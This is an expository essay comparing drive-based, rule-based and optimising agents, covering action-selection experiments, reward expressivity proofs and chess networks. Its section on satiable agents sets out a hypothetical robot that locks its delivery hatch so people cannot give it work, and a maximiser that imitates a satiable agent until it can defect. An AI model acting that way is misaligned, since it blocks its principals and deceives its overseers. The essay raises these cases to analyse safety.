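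For example, suppose the animal is at the food, where the cue for food is 1 and the cue for distant water is 0.2. If both deficits start at 0.5, its drive for food is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and its drive for water is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If its water deficit stays at 0.5, it will keep eating until its food deficit falls below 0.3, well after water has become the larger deficit.

Letting one drive take control has another drawback, which cues don't remove. Suppose an animal has a hazard to its north and food to its west. If avoiding the hazard is the strongest drive, the animal runs south, directly away from it. But going west would also avoid the hazard and bring the animal closer to food. To find this compromise, a controller has to let every drive contribute to the score of every action.

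However, simply adding up preferences can count the same need several times. An animal might prefer to go west because it sees food there, because it remembers other food there and because it hasn't explored that way. If the food it sees is enough to fill it up, the other two reasons lose their value. Tyrrell's preferred mechanism gives the most weight to the strongest preference and limits how much the others add.

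### Tyrrell's comparison of mechanisms

Tyrrell tested five mechanisms in a simulated world where an animal had to find food and water, mate, avoid predators and other hazards, keep clean and return to its den at night. He scored each mechanism by the animal's genetic fitness, which depended on surviving long enough to reproduce. He ran each mechanism 6,600 times in total across four versions of the world.

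One mechanism gave control to the strongest drive, counting cues towards each drive's strength. The second was a strict hierarchy that chose one option at each level, from the general need down to the particular action. In the third, proposed by the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, pressure for a behaviour built up like water in a tank until the animal performed it. The fourth, designed by Pattie Maes, was a network in which possible actions activated and inhibited one another. The fifth, Tyrrell's extension of a design by Rosenblatt and Payton, combined the preferences of all the drives.

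| Mechanism | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| Combined preferences (extended Rosenblatt and Payton) | 8.31 |
| Strongest drive | 6.23 |
| Strict hierarchy | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's pressure model | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | 0.25 |

Lorenz's model did badly because the pressure to perform a behaviour did not track the animal's need for it. In an early version, the pressure to mate grew so large when no mate was available that it overrode the need to escape from predators. Tyrrell set limits on the pressure, but he could not find settings that kept it matched to the animal's deficits as food and water became easier to find. Lorenz's model also predicts that an animal will eventually perform a frustrated behaviour with nothing to direct it at, as when a cat stalks with no prey present. Some animals appear to do this, but Mark Humphrys agrees with Tyrrell that it is a flaw in a method of choosing actions,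 because control should pass between behaviours for a reason.

The ranking supports compromise over letting one drive take control, but the size of the advantage is less certain. More than half of it came from one version of the world, where combined preferences scored 13.38 and the strongest-drive mechanism 8.78. In the version with the lowest scores, they scored 3.61 and 3.29. Tyrrell also tuned every mechanism by hand. His first attempt at Rosenblatt and Payton's design scored zero in every run because it didn't favour eating food over moving towards it. Bryson later built a hierarchical system that outperformed fully parallel ones in the same simulated world, as described in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection*. The quality of the implementation may therefore matter as much as the method.

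### Drives that generate goals

In these mechanisms, a drive leads to an action without the agent representing a goal. CLARION, a computer model of the mind developed by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, adds goals between drives and actions. *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* proposes that a mind needs both implicit drives and explicit goals, and that an agent generates goals from its drives as it encounters different situations.

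CLARION has low-level primary drives, mostly for physical needs such as food, and high-level ones for social needs. An agent can also acquire derived drives while satisfying the primary ones, for example through conditioning. As in Tyrrell's work, the strength of a drive should reflect both the size of the deficit and the opportunities available. Wilson, Helie and Sun's *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems* describes two structures for holding goals, a list and a stack. In a stack, the newest goal is on top, and when the agent finishes that goal, it returns to the one beneath.

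A robot built along these lines might respond to a low battery by adopting the goal "reach the charger". It could then plan a route, open a door on the way and keep going even if the drive to clear its backlog briefly became stronger. An explicit goal can persist while the strength of the drive behind it changes, and a planner can use the goal to choose means that the drive does not specify.

### Agents that share a drive

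In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked whether agents with drives would help one another. In their simplest simulation, only one of two agents has food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 percent chance of falling to low at each step. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

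An agent that regulates only its own energy has no reason to share, because its energy might fall on any step it spends feeding its partner. Yoshida and Man compared this agent with one that could also observe its partner's energy, one whose drive included half of its partner's drive, and one with both features. They trained each version 20 times. Observing the partner's energy without a coupled drive made almost no difference, and the runs stayed short. Both versions with coupled drives learned to keep the pair alive. Of these two, the agent that couldn't observe its partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while the one that could observe it passed food more often when the partner needed it.

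In a harder task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a five-position corridor and carry it to its partner at the other. In one experiment, the agent could not observe its partner's energy directly. It saw only an outward expression, similar to a facial expression, which it could learn to interpret from how its own expressions related to its own energy. When it used its partner's expression only as information, the pair survived for about 350 steps on average. When it added half of its partner's estimated drive to its own, they survived for about 2,150 steps, and when it did both, 2,600 to 2,800.

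The researchers had written the partner's need into the agent's drive, so it isn't surprising that the agent learned to share. The failure of the agents that only observed is more informative, because they had the information they needed to help but their partner's hunger did not affect any quantity they were regulating. Pairs survived for 1,100 to 1,600 steps even when the coupled agent hadn't learned to interpret expressions, and Yoshida and Man say that explaining this will take further experiments.

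### A broader use of "drive"

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines a drive as any influence that arises from a system's interaction with its surroundings and determines whether the system's behaviour continues, stops or changes. This definition doesn't require a set point. In the paper's simulation, a program with only 20 adjustable numbers moves a small body around a virtual dish. Each program has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When it runs out, a slightly altered copy of a surviving program takes over the body. The programs receive no reward and cannot detect how much of their lifetime is left.

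Shkolnikov ran each condition three times, with 2,048 parallel lines of descent. In one world, the populations came to spend 68, 74 and 86 percent of their time near food. Shkolnikov's hand-written program managed 67 percent, and the best constant push, which used no sensors, managed 40.5 percent. Shkolnikov then reversed the sensor that showed whether food was to the left or right. Populations that could no longer change fell below 1 percent, while those that continued to change recovered to more than 40.5 percent in all three runs.

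Selection also produced a solution that Shkolnikov had not intended. In an easier world, where a rough guidance signal already brought the body close to the food, the populations evolved a constant backward push that kept it there. They did not evolve to steer by their sensors, although a handwritten program that did so performed better.

These programs have no drives in the narrower sense, which requires a set point. They convert sensor readings directly into movement, as stimulus-response rules do, and the adaptation happens in the population that supplies the next program. Shkolnikov acknowledges that no individual program learns or shows self-preservation. He proposes attaching a larger system of this kind to a language model, so that the drive would determine what to pursue and the model would work out how. The experiment did not test this.

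### Are satiable agents safer than maximisers?

Some people who worry about powerful AI prefer agents whose drives can be satisfied, arguing that their behaviour is easier to anticipate. An agent with a drive for water might betray a partner who stood between it and a well, but the partner could foresee this and keep the agent supplied with water. An agent trying to make as many paperclips as possible might cooperate for decades and then turn on its partners for a tiny increase in the final number.

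Critics reply that the difference may disappear once a satiable agent plans ahead. Suppose the robot has a full battery and no backlog, and occasional deliveries would cause an average drive of 0.1 at each future step. It can use one step and one unit of charge to lock the delivery hatch permanently. This raises its drive to 1 for that step, after which it can recharge and stay at 0. A robot that considers only the next step leaves the hatch open, because 0.1 is less than 1. A robot that minimises the discounted sum of its future drives compares 1 with 0.1/(1 − γ), and locks the hatch if γ is above 0.9. It therefore stops people from giving it work, even though it never seeks more than a full battery and no backlog.

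Supporters answer that a drive doesn't have to make the agent minimise deviation. It could trigger action only when the agent predicts that a quantity will leave an acceptable range. If the robot tolerated any expected drive below 0.5, it would leave the hatch open whatever its γ. It might still lock the hatch if it expected heavier deliveries, so this design's safety depends on the range and on the agent's predictions.

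Critics also doubt that such an agent could achieve much, since large changes to the world usually require someone to pursue a distant target persistently. If developers select for capable agents, they may select against easily satisfied ones. Supporters point out that evolution has transformed the world without aiming at any final state. They accept that competition favours agents that try to survive, but see no reason why an agent would survive better if it also had an unlimited goal.

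A satiable agent's predictability makes it easier to work with, but also easier to exploit. Anyone who can falsify the robot's battery reading can keep it on its charger. An optimiser can also be exploited if its model of the world is false, but an opponent may find it easier to list the weak points of an agent with a few known drives. It may also be hard to confirm that an agent is satiable, because a maximiser could imitate one until it had a rare opportunity worth taking.

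Satiation limits how much of each quantity an agent seeks, but not what the agent will do to protect those quantities. If the agent plans over a long horizon and tolerates little deviation, the instrumental tendencies that Omohundro called "drives" can return. A short horizon is also dangerous. When two parts arrived at each step, the robot that looked only one step ahead worked until its battery was empty.

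### What a drive represents

In *Human Minds*, the philosopher David Papineau argues that even simple animals with drives represent the outcomes they pursue. He defines a drive as a state whose purpose is to make the animal act in ways that help it get a specific outcome, such as food or safety. The purpose of hunger, for example, is to produce behaviour that leads to food, so he says hunger represents food.

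Papineau extends this to the behaviour itself. Suppose a hungry fish is disposed to snap at small moving objects because its ancestors got food by doing so. The disposition serves its purpose only if snapping at such objects leads to food. He concludes that the disposition represents the causal fact that this behaviour, in this condition, will produce that outcome. The same applies if the animal acquired the disposition through its own experience of reward.

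One objection is that the fish merely has a habit and contains no statement of any such fact. Papineau replies that the disposition must have some physical basis in the animal, and that this basis plays the role a statement would, even though the disposition looks nothing like a sentence. The drive for food, the perception of a small moving object and the disposition together produce the snap, much as a desire and two beliefs would lead a person to act.

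These representations are limited because the animal cannot freely combine them. Papineau imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is threatened. If a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground, the primate will not shake a tree to get some. It has the information that shaking produces apples and that throwing apples repels predators, but only hunger activates the shaking. Conditioning can extend an animal's behaviour a little, as when a dog learns that a bell means food and approaches at the sound, but this links one signal to another and does not combine two means to an end.

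On Papineau's account, if designers can supply the purpose that evolution supplies in animals, the part of the robot's drive that rises as its battery empties would represent a full battery, and the part that rises with the backlog would represent an empty bench. An observer can then attribute two wants to the robot, whose strengths change from step to step. With a full battery and an empty bench, it wants nothing. With a full battery and two parts waiting, it wants only to clear its backlog. With 2 units of charge and one part waiting, the two wants are equally strong, and it charges because working would make the shortage of charge much worse.

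Assuming that the robot had a single lasting goal would make its behaviour harder to predict. If its goal were to clear as many parts as possible, it would have had no reason to stop and charge a battery that was already two-thirds full. If its goal were to stay in operation, it would not have used its last unit of charge to clear two more parts when the deliveries doubled.

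## Whether one type can be rewritten as another

An observer could still describe the robot with two drives as pursuing a single goal, because its formula adds both deviations into one number that the robot keeps low. Similar redescriptions exist for the other types. If every type could be rewritten as every other, the four types would only be four descriptions of the same thing. Some of these redescriptions hold in all circumstances, while others fail when the robot's surroundings change. One fits any behaviour, so an observer learns nothing from it.

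### Every policy maximises something

Any robot can appear to be a perfect maximiser if we define its utility function from its policy. The function gives 1 point each time the robot does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, so the robot scores 1 at every step. This is true even of the rule-based robot that presses CHARGE forever at a dead charger.

Under this recipe, a robot that departs from the policy can outscore one that follows it. If the policy is always to work, a robot that follows it runs out of charge after three steps and scores 3. A second robot that works twice, charges once and then works three more times makes five of the prescribed moves and scores 5. The function must therefore give no points after the first departure from the policy, which reduces the second robot's score to 2.

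The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction in 2018 against a popular argument about advanced AI. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people concluded that a very capable agent, which would have no inconsistencies that humans could spot, must pursue goals in the world. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's answer that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed.

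Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches because its motors are wired to a random number generator. A robot that was trying to twitch as much as possible would protect its motors, since a broken robot can't twitch, and it might collect spare parts. The random robot does neither, though an observer can still say that it maximises twitching. If it breaks down, the observer has to pick a utility function that assigned the highest utility to breaking down at that moment.

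Even behaviour that seems inconsistent can be described as maximising a utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies. Its preferences seem circular, but a utility function defined over whole histories can assign higher utility to a history that includes all three trades.

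Critics reply that training would remove such habits, because most training grades an agent on results, and an agent that goes round in circles gets poor results. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The *Comment* accepts that Shah's argument is sound but holds that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Shah can accept the point about training, because it relies on a fact about how people build agents, and the original argument was supposed to work without such a fact.

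The argument makes it hard to identify an optimiser from a log of its behaviour, since every log fits some utility function. However, the invented function is useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the policy. By contrast, someone who had never seen the robot could use the function "1 point for each WORK, with γ = 0.9" to work out what the robot would do, including with a charger that nobody had yet built. Researchers have tried to base formal measures of goal-directedness on differences of this kind.

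### Drives written as reward

Keramati and Gutkin's proof that maximising drive reduction keeps deviations small takes only a few lines. Let D₀ be the robot's present drive and D₁, D₂ and so on its drive after each later step. The reward for a step is the fall in drive, so the discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, once subtracted in full and once added back with a weight of γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, the two appearances of D₂ leave −γ(1 − γ)D₂. If γ is below 1 and the drive can't grow without limit, the whole sum is therefore

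D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The robot can't change D₀, so the only way to increase its total reward is to reduce the discounted sum of its later drives.

For example, suppose the robot regulates only its battery, with a drive of (3 − b)², and has 2 units of charge, so its drive is 1. If it charges immediately, the drive falls to 0 and the reward is 1. If it works first, the drive rises to 4, for a reward of −3, and then charging brings a reward of 4. At γ = 0.9, working first gives a discounted return of −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so the robot charges immediately.

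With γ = 1, the detour is worth −3 + 4 = 1, the same as charging immediately. The intermediate drives cancel, so the total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. A robot that went back and forth between 1 and 2 units a thousand times before filling its battery would also score 1. All routes to the set point earn the same total, so the reward does not favour the shortest. The proof therefore requires discounting, as Yoshida and colleagues note.

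They also mention a link to reward shaping, in which designers add bonuses to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. A bonus of D₀ − γD₁ for the first step, D₁ − γD₂ for the second and so on would add up to D₀ on every route, whatever the value of γ. The plain fall in drive differs from this bonus by (1 − γ) times the new drive, and only that small difference steers the robot.

A drive-based controller that plans ahead is therefore a discounted optimiser whose reward is the fall in its drive. The robot with a battery and a backlog, which considered only the next step, is the special case in which the discount factor γ is 0. The two descriptions remain equivalent even if someone alters the charger or doubles the deliveries, because both rank the robot's options in the same order.

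It doesn't cover every drive-based design. Tyrrell's dithering animal, which always acted on its strongest drive, never calculated the discounted sum of its drives. An animal minimising that sum would generally stay and eat for longer.

The same arithmetic can also describe the points-earning robot as drive-based. The robot can earn at most 1 point per step, so an observer could call 1 point per step its set point and the shortfall its drive. Minimising the discounted shortfall is the same as maximising discounted points. But the robot has to recharge, so it can't stay at this set point, and its earnings don't measure its own condition. A planning drive-based controller differs from other discounted optimisers in what its score measures, and in whether that quantity can reach a level at which the robot has nothing left to do.

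### Goals that no reward can express

According to Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, all goals, not only drives, can be expressed as rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this depends on what a reward may take into account. They studied Markov rewards, which depend on the agent's current state, its action and perhaps the next state, but on nothing earlier. They considered three kinds of task that a designer might have in mind for a learning agent: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

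In one example, Alice wants Bob to always move in the same direction on a grid, and doesn't mind which. A Markov reward for stepping left from a particular square can't depend on whether Bob's earlier steps were also to the left.

A smaller example has two states with two possible actions in each, and Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state. One acceptable policy takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and the other does the reverse. If both policies earn the maximum reward, the two actions must be equally good in each state. But then Bob could also earn the maximum by taking the same action in both states, which Alice wanted to rule out.

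A task can also be inexpressible because it concerns choices that never arise. A robot that always charges at 2 units never gets down to 1. Alice may also want it to be disposed to charge at 1 unit, but no reward can make a robot with that disposition score higher than one without it.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. They also found an efficient method for constructing a suitable reward or determining that none exists. But even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both, so Alice may need to know exactly which environment Bob will work in.

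Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem puts four conditions on such preferences:

- Completeness: the preferences rank every pair of options, though they may rank them as equal.
- Transitivity: the preferences don't go round in circles.
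- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

If a goal meets these conditions, every history has a utility, and a designer can set the reward at each step to the change in utility. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it is nearly as easy to invent as the function that gives a robot 1 point for following its own policy.

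A Markov reward requires a fifth condition. Putting the same experience in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and the factor may depend only on that experience. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions. The utility of an experience t followed by a history h is then

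u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The discounted and episodic optimisers share a formula and differ only in the discount γ(t), which determines how the weight on later rewards falls and can vary from one experience to another. A constant value below 1 gives the discounted optimiser, while a value of 1 during an episode and 0 at the end gives the episodic one.

Alice's two-state task breaks the fifth condition. If Bob takes action 1 in the first state, she prefers that he take action 2 in the second, and if he takes action 2 in the first, she prefers that he then take action 1. The earlier experience reverses her preference, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that. The hyperbolic agent also breaks the condition. It prefers 6 points now to 10 points one step later, but it prefers the 10 points if an empty step is added before both.

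Some ordinary goals break the other conditions. Suppose the robot's owner wants as many points as possible with at most a 10 percent chance that the robot runs flat. The owner prefers a plan that safely earns 5 points to one that earns 10 points with a 20 percent chance of running flat, because the second plan exceeds the limit. If each plan is mixed equally with another safe plan that earns 5 points, the risky mixture has only a 10 percent chance of running flat and earns 7.5 points on average, against 5 for the safe mixture. The owner's preference therefore reverses, which breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for goals with constraints in general.

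Designers can sometimes overcome these limits by adding information to the state. Suppose the owner wants exactly 5 points. The robot should work if it has 4 points and stop once it has 5, but it can't tell from its battery reading how many it has. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a "stock", a running total of past rewards adjusted for discounting. They use it for several kinds of goal, including keeping quantities near a target, as drives do. They also trained a single agent to finish the video game Pong with whichever score they requested from a range.

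Another option is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward signals together can pick out any set of deterministic policies (those that involve no chance). Bowling and colleagues point out that a goal that needs more than one reward must break at least one of their conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a single reward can't represent a goal whose values can't be compared or measured on one scale. An owner who would not give up any safety for any number of points has a goal like this.

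The claim that every agent is really a reward maximiser is therefore false if the reward may depend only on the current state and action, and close to empty if the reward may depend on the whole past.

### Optimisation stored as a rule

An optimiser can also turn into something very like a rule. Beren Millidge, in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A direct optimiser, such as a program that searches through chess moves, works out its response when it meets a situation. An amortised optimiser has already learned a function from situations to good responses, and only has to apply it. Learning the function takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little.

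The robot's 36-entry table from backward induction is a small example. A robot that redoes the calculation at every step and a robot that looks up the stored answers will act identically for all 12 steps. If someone tells both about a faster way to recharge, only the robot that recalculates can use the information.

Millidge expects this difference to matter for safety. With enough time, a direct optimiser can find plans unlike anything it has done before, while an amortised one tends to stay close to the examples it learned from. Many systems, such as AlphaGo, combine the two. Millidge counts Q-learning as amortised, although it belongs with the optimisers in this typology.

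Chess shows how much optimisation a fixed function can store. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches ahead, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million adjustable numbers. The program uses the network to rate each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without searching through the opponent's replies.

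The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of a set of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33 percent of which began from positions in its training data, so it can't have relied on memorised positions. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates scored 2713. Ruoss and colleagues called the result against people "grandmaster level". In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label because online ratings are much higher than tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in games with long time limits.

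Under the typology, this program is an optimiser because it compares its options by a learned estimate of their results. But Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict Stockfish's best move directly, without rating the alternatives, which makes them stimulus-response rules. In a comparison of smaller networks, those that rated moves solved 83.3 percent of puzzles, and those that predicted the best move solved 65.7 percent. Much of the gap probably came from the amount of training data, because each position supplied about 30 ratings but only one best move. Training on Stockfish's output can therefore produce either an optimiser or a stimulus-response rule, depending on what the network learns to predict.

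The program had a weakness similar to that of the robot with γ = 1. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100 percent chance of winning, however many moves it took. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore had the same value, and the program sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

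Later networks still have trouble with long sequences of moves. Miłosz and colleagues started from a network made by the Leela Chess Zero project, which had learned to imitate the results of a search. Playing without search, it solved 99.9 percent of puzzles with a mate in one but only 58.0 percent of those with a mate in five. Further training on games against itself, still without search, raised its score on mates in four from 77 to 81 percent but hardly changed its playing strength. They also cite evidence that networks of this kind represent future moves internally, so a program with no search outside the network might still do something like a search inside it.

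Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to predict Stockfish's preferred move, then entered it in tournaments of chess and its variants against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it came third of six. It came fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, and last in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It still made legal moves about 96 percent of the time in Horde, so it had learned much more than a list of positions, but its strategy carried over less well than its ability to make legal moves.

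The search engines coped with the shuffled pieces because they calculated their moves afresh. Horde, however, changes the goal. Black has no king to checkmate, so ordinary Stockfish can't play it, and the researchers had to use a version built for chess variants. Search lets a program find new ways to reach its goal when circumstances change, but someone still has to supply a new goal.

### A charger that fills only to 2 units

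A single change to the robot's charger can make a rule and an optimiser behave differently, even if they had matched perfectly before. The rule-following robot charges when its red light comes on at 1 unit. With the original charger, a discounted optimiser with γ = 0.58 also recharges at 1 unit, because its γ is above the threshold of 0.544. Both robots repeat WORK, WORK, CHARGE indefinitely.

Suppose the charger wears out and fills the battery only to 2 units. With 1 unit left, the optimiser can work now for 1 point and stop. If it charges instead, it can either work on each of the next two steps before running flat, which is worth γ + γ², or recharge each time it gets back to 1 unit, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²). Both options beat 1 point only if γ + γ² is greater than 1, so the threshold rises to about 0.618. At γ = 0.58, charging is worth at most about 0.92, so the optimiser uses its last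 unit and stops for good. The rule-based robot still charges when its red light comes on.

The table shows the first 12 steps with the worn charger, starting from 3 units. It includes two robots that learned their values by Q-learning with the original charger, at γ = 0.58. One replaces its old estimates completely after each step, and the other has stopped learning.

| Robot | Actions | Points |
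|---|---|---|
| Red-light rule | WORK, WORK, then CHARGE and WORK in turn | 7 |
| Optimiser that knows about the worn charger | WORK three times, then a permanent stop | 3 |
| Q-learner that is still learning | WORK, WORK, CHARGE, WORK, WORK, then a permanent stop | 4 |
| Q-learner that has stopped learning | WORK, WORK, then CHARGE and WORK in turn | 7 |

The rule earns more points over 12 steps, but the optimiser chooses correctly by its own discounted standard, under which the full sequence is worth 1.92 and following the rule is worth 1.87.

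The Q-learner that is still learning charges once because its old estimate for charging, 1.14, is higher than the 1 point it expects from working. The charge takes it only to 2 units, and its estimate for charging falls to 0.96. The next time it reaches 1 unit, it works and runs flat. The Q-learner that has stopped learning keeps its estimate of 1.14, so it keeps charging, as the rule does. It still compares its two estimates each time, though neither accounts for the worn charger.

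A change in behaviour can therefore show that a robot is using new information about results, but a robot that keeps acting the same way isn't necessarily following a rule. An optimiser with γ = 0.9 would also keep charging, because 0.9 is above both thresholds. To distinguish it from a rule-following robot, an observer would need a bigger change, such as a charger that adds no charge.

An engineer could patch the rule for each new charger, but the optimiser can use one calculation for all of them. If a charger fills to level n, the optimiser recharges at 1 unit whenever γ + γ² + … + γⁿ is greater than 1. A long enough rule can copy an optimiser's behaviour under any list of changes its designer has foreseen, so behaviour under those changes can't show which type a robot is either.

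The typology must therefore classify robots by mechanism, meaning what a robot stores, what it calculates when it acts and whether new information can change that calculation. The best external evidence of a robot's mechanism is how it behaves when conditions change in unfamiliar ways.

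## Other classifications and the order of the types

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies objects by what they do to their surroundings and how this depends on what happens to them. It deliberately ignores their internal structure, which lets it describe torpedoes and cats in the same terms. Later schemes classify agents by their internal structure, and several rank them from simple to sophisticated, but these rankings place drives at different points.

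### Purpose, feedback and prediction

Rosenblueth and colleagues start with active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. They call it purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition, such as hitting a target. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, but a clock isn't, because its movement does not lead towards any final condition, even though someone designed it for a purpose. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague but consider the concept of purpose too useful to give up.

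Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal correct it while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for this. Behaviour with feedback can also be predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba follows whatever attracts it without predicting its path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

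Under this scheme, the rule-based robot and the discounted optimiser belong to the same class if they behave the same way. Drive-based controllers fall into different classes because some react only to the present drive, while others, such as Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals, act before a disturbance occurs.

Prediction appears in the scheme only as a subdivision of feedback, but a robot can predict without using feedback. Suppose the episodic optimiser plans all 12 actions at the start and carries them out without reading its battery again. It still earns 9 points if the hardware works, but if the charger is dead, it runs flat on the fourth step because it never checks whether charging worked. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature and lumps everything else together, and that many other classifications are possible.

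### Reflexes, models, goals and utilities

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first edition 1995) classifies agents by what their programs work out before acting. A simple reflex agent applies condition-action rules to its current observation. A model-based reflex agent also follows rules but keeps track of parts of the world it can't currently see. The two-square vacuum cleaner is a simple reflex agent and could stop shuttling if it remembered which squares it had cleaned. A goal-based agent looks for actions that lead to a desired state. A utility-based agent scores states by how desirable they are, so it can trade one aim off against another.

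Stimulus-response rules cover both kinds of reflex agent. The episodic and discounted optimisers are both utility-based. Drives have no category of their own. A robot that charges whenever its battery is low could be a simple reflex agent that treats the battery reading as just another observation, while a robot that minimises its future drives is utility-based.

An agent of a higher type doesn't need everything the lower types have. The discounted optimiser, for example, doesn't need a memory of past observations, because its battery reading gives it all the information it needs about its present state.

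### Dennett's tower and Godfrey-Smith's network

*Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) summarises Daniel Dennett's ranking of creatures by how they come to behave well. Darwinian creatures adapt only over generations, through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures try out actions internally, so they can reject a bad one without suffering its consequences. Gregorian creatures use social tools, especially language, to benefit from what others have discovered.

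If designers built many rule-based robots and copied only the most successful, the robots would adapt as Darwinian creatures do. The Q-learner is Skinnerian, and the robot that uses backward induction is Popperian. This classification doesn't depend on whether a robot earns points or regulates its battery. A Q-learner whose reward was the reduction in its drive would still be Skinnerian.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that in some discussions Dennett makes it too easy to be Popperian, by requiring only that an animal use information from its surroundings to filter which new behaviours it tries. Fish meet this requirement. But an animal can filter its behaviour this way merely by learning that one event predicts another. Godfrey-Smith requires a Popperian creature to assess internally what an action would lead to. People can do this, and perhaps some other mammals and birds can too.

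Godfrey-Smith also adds a level for creatures that learn which events go together, as Pavlov's dogs did with the bell and the food. He calls them Humean, after the philosopher David Hume. An animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad ones could still learn these associations, whereas trial-and-error learning requires some way for the results of an action to change later behaviour. A 2013 review of invertebrate learning fits this order. It cites reports of Humean learning in spiders, wasps and a worm with only 302 neurons, but none of trial-and-error learning in those animals. Every animal known to learn by trial and error also seemed capable of Humean learning. Godfrey-Smith is cautious about the gaps, because experimenters may have used the wrong stimuli or left negative results unpublished.

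Above the Skinnerian level, he replaces the tower with a network, in which no single ability comes next after trial-and-error learning. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects can apply the rule to sizes they have never seen. Stingrays and tortoises can imitate, and some animals make mental maps. Fewer animals can see the wind shake fruit from a branch and realise that shaking the branch themselves would work too. When Alex Taylor and colleagues tested for something similar with a puzzle box, two-year-old children succeeded and New Caledonian crows did not. Bees may therefore be able to map, imitate and handle abstract relations without having a rich notion of cause.

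Even the lower part of the tower may apply only to animals. A chess engine can test moves internally, as a Popperian creature does, without ever having learned anything by association or reward. Godfrey-Smith says it isn't clear which parts of the order are matters of principle and which only describe how evolution happened to go.

### Papineau's levels

Papineau's *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) ranks creatures by what their responses depend on, from a fixed response up to a choice between needs. For example, a robot that always works makes a fixed response, while one that charges whenever it is next to a charger responds to its circumstances. One that charges there only if its battery is also low responds to a need as well. If that robot also has a backlog of work, it must somehow choose which need to serve.

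This ranking puts drives above plain rules because a creature with drives can respond to the same observation in different ways. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, gives the example of a rat that has earned food by pressing a lever when a bell rings. If the rat has linked only the bell and the lever, it will press whether or not it is hungry. If it has also learned that pressing brings food, it will press only when hungry, and it could learn to pull a chain at the same bell when thirsty.

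Papineau has had more trouble identifying the top of the ranking. In *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think* (2001), he proposed that animals use only those means to an end that they or their ancestors have used before, while humans can also learn new means by observation. In *Human Minds*, he considered and rejected a very similar claim, because a dog conditioned to a bell will approach when it hears the sound even if neither it nor any ancestor has ever got food by doing so.

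### Are drives above or below preferences?

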